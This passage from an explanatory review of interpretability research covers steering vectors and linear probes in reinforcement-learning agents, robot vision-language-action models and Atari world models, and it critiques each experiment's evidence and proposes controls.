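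In experiments on football teams trained by reinforcement learning, a steering vector for passing raised one team's completed passes from 6 to about 30 per match, while a random vector had no such effect. Results for other behaviours were mixed. The most attacking team took fewer shots on average with a vector meant to increase them, though the number of shots varied greatly between matches.

A direction found using reward may not work on new cases. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes an edit trained with REINFORCE that raised reward during training but did no better than a random direction of the same size on 12 held-out tasks.

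### Susceptibilities in a cheese-seeking agent

Steering can also test conclusions that researchers draw from a network's weights. In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (2026), Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues trained agents with REINFORCE to find cheese on an 11×11 grid. In their main experiments, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agents typically learned in three stages. They first moved up or left at random, whatever the picture showed, then headed for the corner, and finally went to the cheese. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) had found that during such transitions, lost reward falls rapidly and the solution becomes more complex.

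A susceptibility measures how strongly one part of a network responds when one starting position becomes slightly more common in training. *Structural Inference* (2025) had applied the idea to small language models. To estimate it for an agent, Elliott and colleagues sample many sets of weights w close to the trained ones, with

probability of w ∝ exp(−nβG(w)) φ(w)

G(w) is the regret, the reward that the policy loses compared with the best possible one. The constants n and β set how strongly the sampling avoids regret, and φ keeps the samples near the trained weights. The susceptibility of a layer C is then

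χ = (1/nβ) × d(average regret from varying only layer C)/dh

where h is a small increase in how often the chosen position occurs. A positive value means that the increase makes the layer's part of the solution more complex, and a negative value means that it makes it simpler. The researchers don't need to retrain the agent for each position, because they can estimate χ from how the relevant regrets vary together across the samples.

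At the start of the third stage, the agents reached the cheese equally well from every side, but the susceptibilities fell into two groups. They were lower when the agent was to the right of the cheese, below it, or both, where its earlier habit of heading for the corner already led to the cheese. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network kept a simpler routine for these positions and developed a more complex one for the rest. Even when the cheese was equally likely to be anywhere, 79% of networks treated one or two directions differently, and the starting weights mostly determined which ones.

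To check this by steering, the researchers recorded the activations a at some layer, moved the cheese to the mirror-image position on the other side of the mouse, and recorded the new activations a_M. They then used the edit

a' = a + s(a_M − a)

and looked for the smallest s at which the preferred move no longer led towards the cheese. At s = 1, the edit replaces the activations completely with the mirrored ones. The researchers expected a more specialised routine to be harder to disrupt. In 79 networks trained with uniformly placed cheese, the special directions did need a larger edit in the later layers, by about 0.08 on average in the last hidden layer. The difference had the expected sign in 76% of the networks. In the first layer, there was a small difference in the opposite direction.

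This supports the claim that the network treats the directions differently, but not that it uses separate routines. A position where the correct move has a much higher logit than the alternatives will also need a larger edit, whatever computation produced the logits. Comparing positions with equal logit gaps would help separate these explanations.

Further results weaken the leftover-routine explanation. In networks trained with the cheese fixed in the corner half the time, "right" and "down" were harder to steer in nearly every case, even where their susceptibilities didn't stand out. Those positions were more common in training, which could have widened the gaps between their logits. Networks that had skipped the corner-seeking stage also showed a larger difference in steering than networks that had gone through it, the opposite of what we would expect if a leftover routine were the cause.

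A training experiment gives stronger evidence that susceptibilities detect something important. During the first stage, a small group of starting positions stood out even though the agent couldn't earn a reward from them. Removing these positions from training reduced the share of networks that reached the third stage from 91% to 67%, while removing a mirrored set of positions left it at 89%.

### A robot and two mugs

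A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for a robot. Most such models start from a network trained on images and text and then learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, not from reward.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, on a simulated task in which a robot arm puts a white mug and a yellow-and-white mug on separate plates. The model plans eight movements at a time. A small network called the action head converts the last layer's activations into these movements, so the researchers could edit the activations and immediately compute the resulting movements.

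They trained two kinds of probe. A static probe predicts a quantity's current value, such as the height of a mug. An action probe predicts how much a proposed sequence of movements will change that value:

predicted change = z · L S

Here z holds the main components of the activations, S is a list of numbers summarising the movements and their order, and L is a trained matrix. To train the action probe, the researchers restored the simulator to 404 recorded moments and ran 32 sequences of movements from each. On held-out episodes, the probe explained 90% to 98% of the variation in how the mugs moved.

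The action probe's output can be increased in two ways. One is to hold the movements fixed and change z, which gives the direction L S. This changes what the probe reads but takes no account of how the action head responds. The other first uses the probe to find which changes in the movements would raise the quantity, Lᵀz. It then uses the action head to find which changes in the activations would produce those movements:

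v = Jᵀ(Lᵀz)

J is the matrix of derivatives that gives the effect of each component of z on each entry of S.

For comparison, the researchers computed the best local direction by making small edits and measuring their results in the simulator. They scaled all the directions to the same length and tested each at 20 held-out moments for each of seven quantities. The table shows the median difference, in millimetres, between the strongest positive and negative edits after one sequence of eight movements:

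| Quantity increased | Static probe | Action probe alone | Action probe with head | Simulator gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper height | −4.2 | +0.4 | +9.8 | +9.5 | +0.6 |
| White mug height | −2.2 | +2.1 | +12.9 | +12.9 | −0.6 |
| Yellow-and-white mug height | −2.1 | +5.5 | +11.2 | +11.6 | −1.0 |
| White mug's closeness to its plate | −11.3 | +7.6 | +11.9 | +12.3 | −1.8 |
| Yellow-and-white mug's closeness to its plate | +3.5 | +9.2 | +12.2 | +12.4 | −0.2 |
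| Gripper's closeness to white mug | 0.0 | +5.3 | +8.9 | +9.0 | +0.2 |
| Gripper's closeness to yellow-and-white mug | +2.9 | +1.7 | +9.3 | +9.4 | −0.4 |

The static probe explained 94% of the variation in the gripper's height, but moving the activations towards "higher" made the gripper go lower. The made-up robot above behaves the same way, because its network corrects for a gripper that seems too high. Jeong and colleagues mentioned this explanation but didn't test it.

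The direction that included the action head almost exactly matched the simulator gradient, and it steadily increased the quantity at 138 of the 140 moments. This is convincing evidence that the direction controls the robot's next movements, but weaker evidence that the model uses a representation of the mugs, since the edit acts just before the output. When the gripper is holding a mug, for example, any edit that lifts the arm will also lift the mug. A useful comparison would be a fixed "lift the arm" direction computed from the action head alone.

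When the researchers repeated the edit before each of six sequences, over 2.4 seconds, the effects added up. The gripper ended 11.8 cm from the white mug without steering, 9 cm from it when steered closer, and 20 cm from it when steered further away. Steering towards the yellow-and-white mug reduced the distance to that mug from 26.9 to 24.1 cm, but the robot still headed for the white mug first.

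### Steering away from failure

The classifier in *RoboIRS* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether a robot is failing at its task. The main experiments used π0.5, another vision-language-action model fine-tuned on demonstrations, in scenes that differed from its training data. For each of 15 simulated tasks, the researchers trained linear classifiers on activations from up to ten successful and ten failed attempts, then used the classifiers' weights as steering vectors.

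The edit raised average success from 44.4% to 66.2%. A random direction gave 44.0%, and a vector computed from the difference between successful and failed attempts gave 62.6%. On two real-robot tasks, successes out of 50 attempts rose from 12 to 22 on one and from 6 to 16 on the other. The researchers chose the strength of the edit for each simulated task in separate trial runs, which limits how much of the gain could be due to lucky selection. However, they describe testing only one random direction, and the success of random vectors varied widely in Sokoban.

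In six of the 15 tasks, including three of those with the largest gains, the researchers added the classifier's weights rather than subtracting them, even though the weights point towards failure. The weights therefore don't form a simple axis from failure to success. Lei and colleagues suggest that each vector represents some factor that a task may need more or less of, and warn that a direction that predicts an outcome doesn't necessarily cause it.

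One of these vectors seems to have changed which object the robot chose. After the researchers swapped the objects' positions, the unedited robot often picked up butter instead of alphabet soup, while the steered robot usually picked up the soup. But in another scene with the same instruction, where the robot's usual mistake was to pick up salad dressing, the same vector lowered success to 46%. The vector may have corrected a particular confusion without representing "soup" as a goal.

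### Monitoring progress without steering

A probe can be useful even if the policy doesn't use the information the probe reads. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on π0.5's activations to predict how much of a task remained, using only successful demonstrations. The label fell steadily from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. On new successful attempts, the probe explained 83% of the variation in this label, compared with 69% for a probe on PaliGemma, the image-and-text model π0.5 is built on.

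To detect failures, the researchers subtracted the progress expected by that time from the probe's estimate:

score = predicted fraction remaining − (1 − t/μ)

where t is the time elapsed and μ is the average length of a successful attempt. A high score means that the robot is behind schedule. In simulation, a randomly chosen failed attempt scored higher than a successful one 91% of the time. For individual moments, the figure was 79% in simulation and 78% on a real robot. The method did badly at pouring coffee beans, where the real-robot figure was 26%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

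Part of this success may come from the formula's use of elapsed time. The score rises over time even if the probe's output never changes, and failed attempts usually continue until the time limit. The activations do matter, because the same formula worked much less well with activations from a model trained to judge robot videos. But a comparison with a baseline that uses only elapsed time would show how much the activations contribute to detecting failure.

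### Ball positions in a learned simulator

A world model is a network that predicts what an environment will do next, so that an agent can practise on its predictions instead of in the real environment. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two such models, IRIS and DIAMOND, of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer. DIAMOND generates the next frame by gradually removing noise from an image. Both learned to predict the game, not to earn reward or imitate a player.

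For Breakout, the best linear probes had these r² scores:

| What the probe predicts | Raw pixels | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's horizontal position | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball's vertical position | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Paddle's position | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A negative score means the probe did worse than always guessing the average. The paddle's position and the game score are easy to read from the pixels, so high probe scores for them don't show what the models learned. The ball is also visible in the pixels, but a linear probe can read its position much more easily from the activations. In IRIS, most of this improvement comes before the transformer predicts anything. A probe on the stage that compresses the frame already scored 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position.

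Zhang also added the probes' weight vectors to IRIS's activations. Larger edits changed the predicted tokens more, with a correlation of at least 0.96 between edit size and the KL divergence of the predictions. Zhang takes this as evidence that the model uses the representations. But as in the partner experiment, KL divergence doesn't measure whether an edit had the predicted effect. A better test would shift the ball's encoded position to the right, generate the next frame, and check whether the ball appears further right than after a random edit of the same size.

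In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026), directions read by a probe also changed the output of three models that generate videos. The researchers selected videos in which an object rolled left, added the probe's direction for "right", and counted how often the object rolled right instead. As a control, they added the opposite direction, which should reverse none of the videos. The "right" direction worked far better than the control in all three models, and better than asking for rightward motion in the prompt.

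Even so, finding a variable in a world model doesn't show that a policy represents it. A simulator has to predict everything on the screen, including the score, whether or not a player needs it. In IRIS and DIAMOND, a separate network chooses the actions. It is trained by reinforcement learning inside the simulator, but it receives the generated frames, not the activations that Zhang probed. It might respond only to the gap between the ball and the paddle, even if the simulator represents both positions exactly.

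Researchers could connect the two by editing the simulator's activations to move the ball and recording how the policy responds to the resulting frames. If the paddle followed the displaced ball, the policy would be using the ball's position in the frames. They would still have to probe and edit the policy's own activations to find out how it represents that position.
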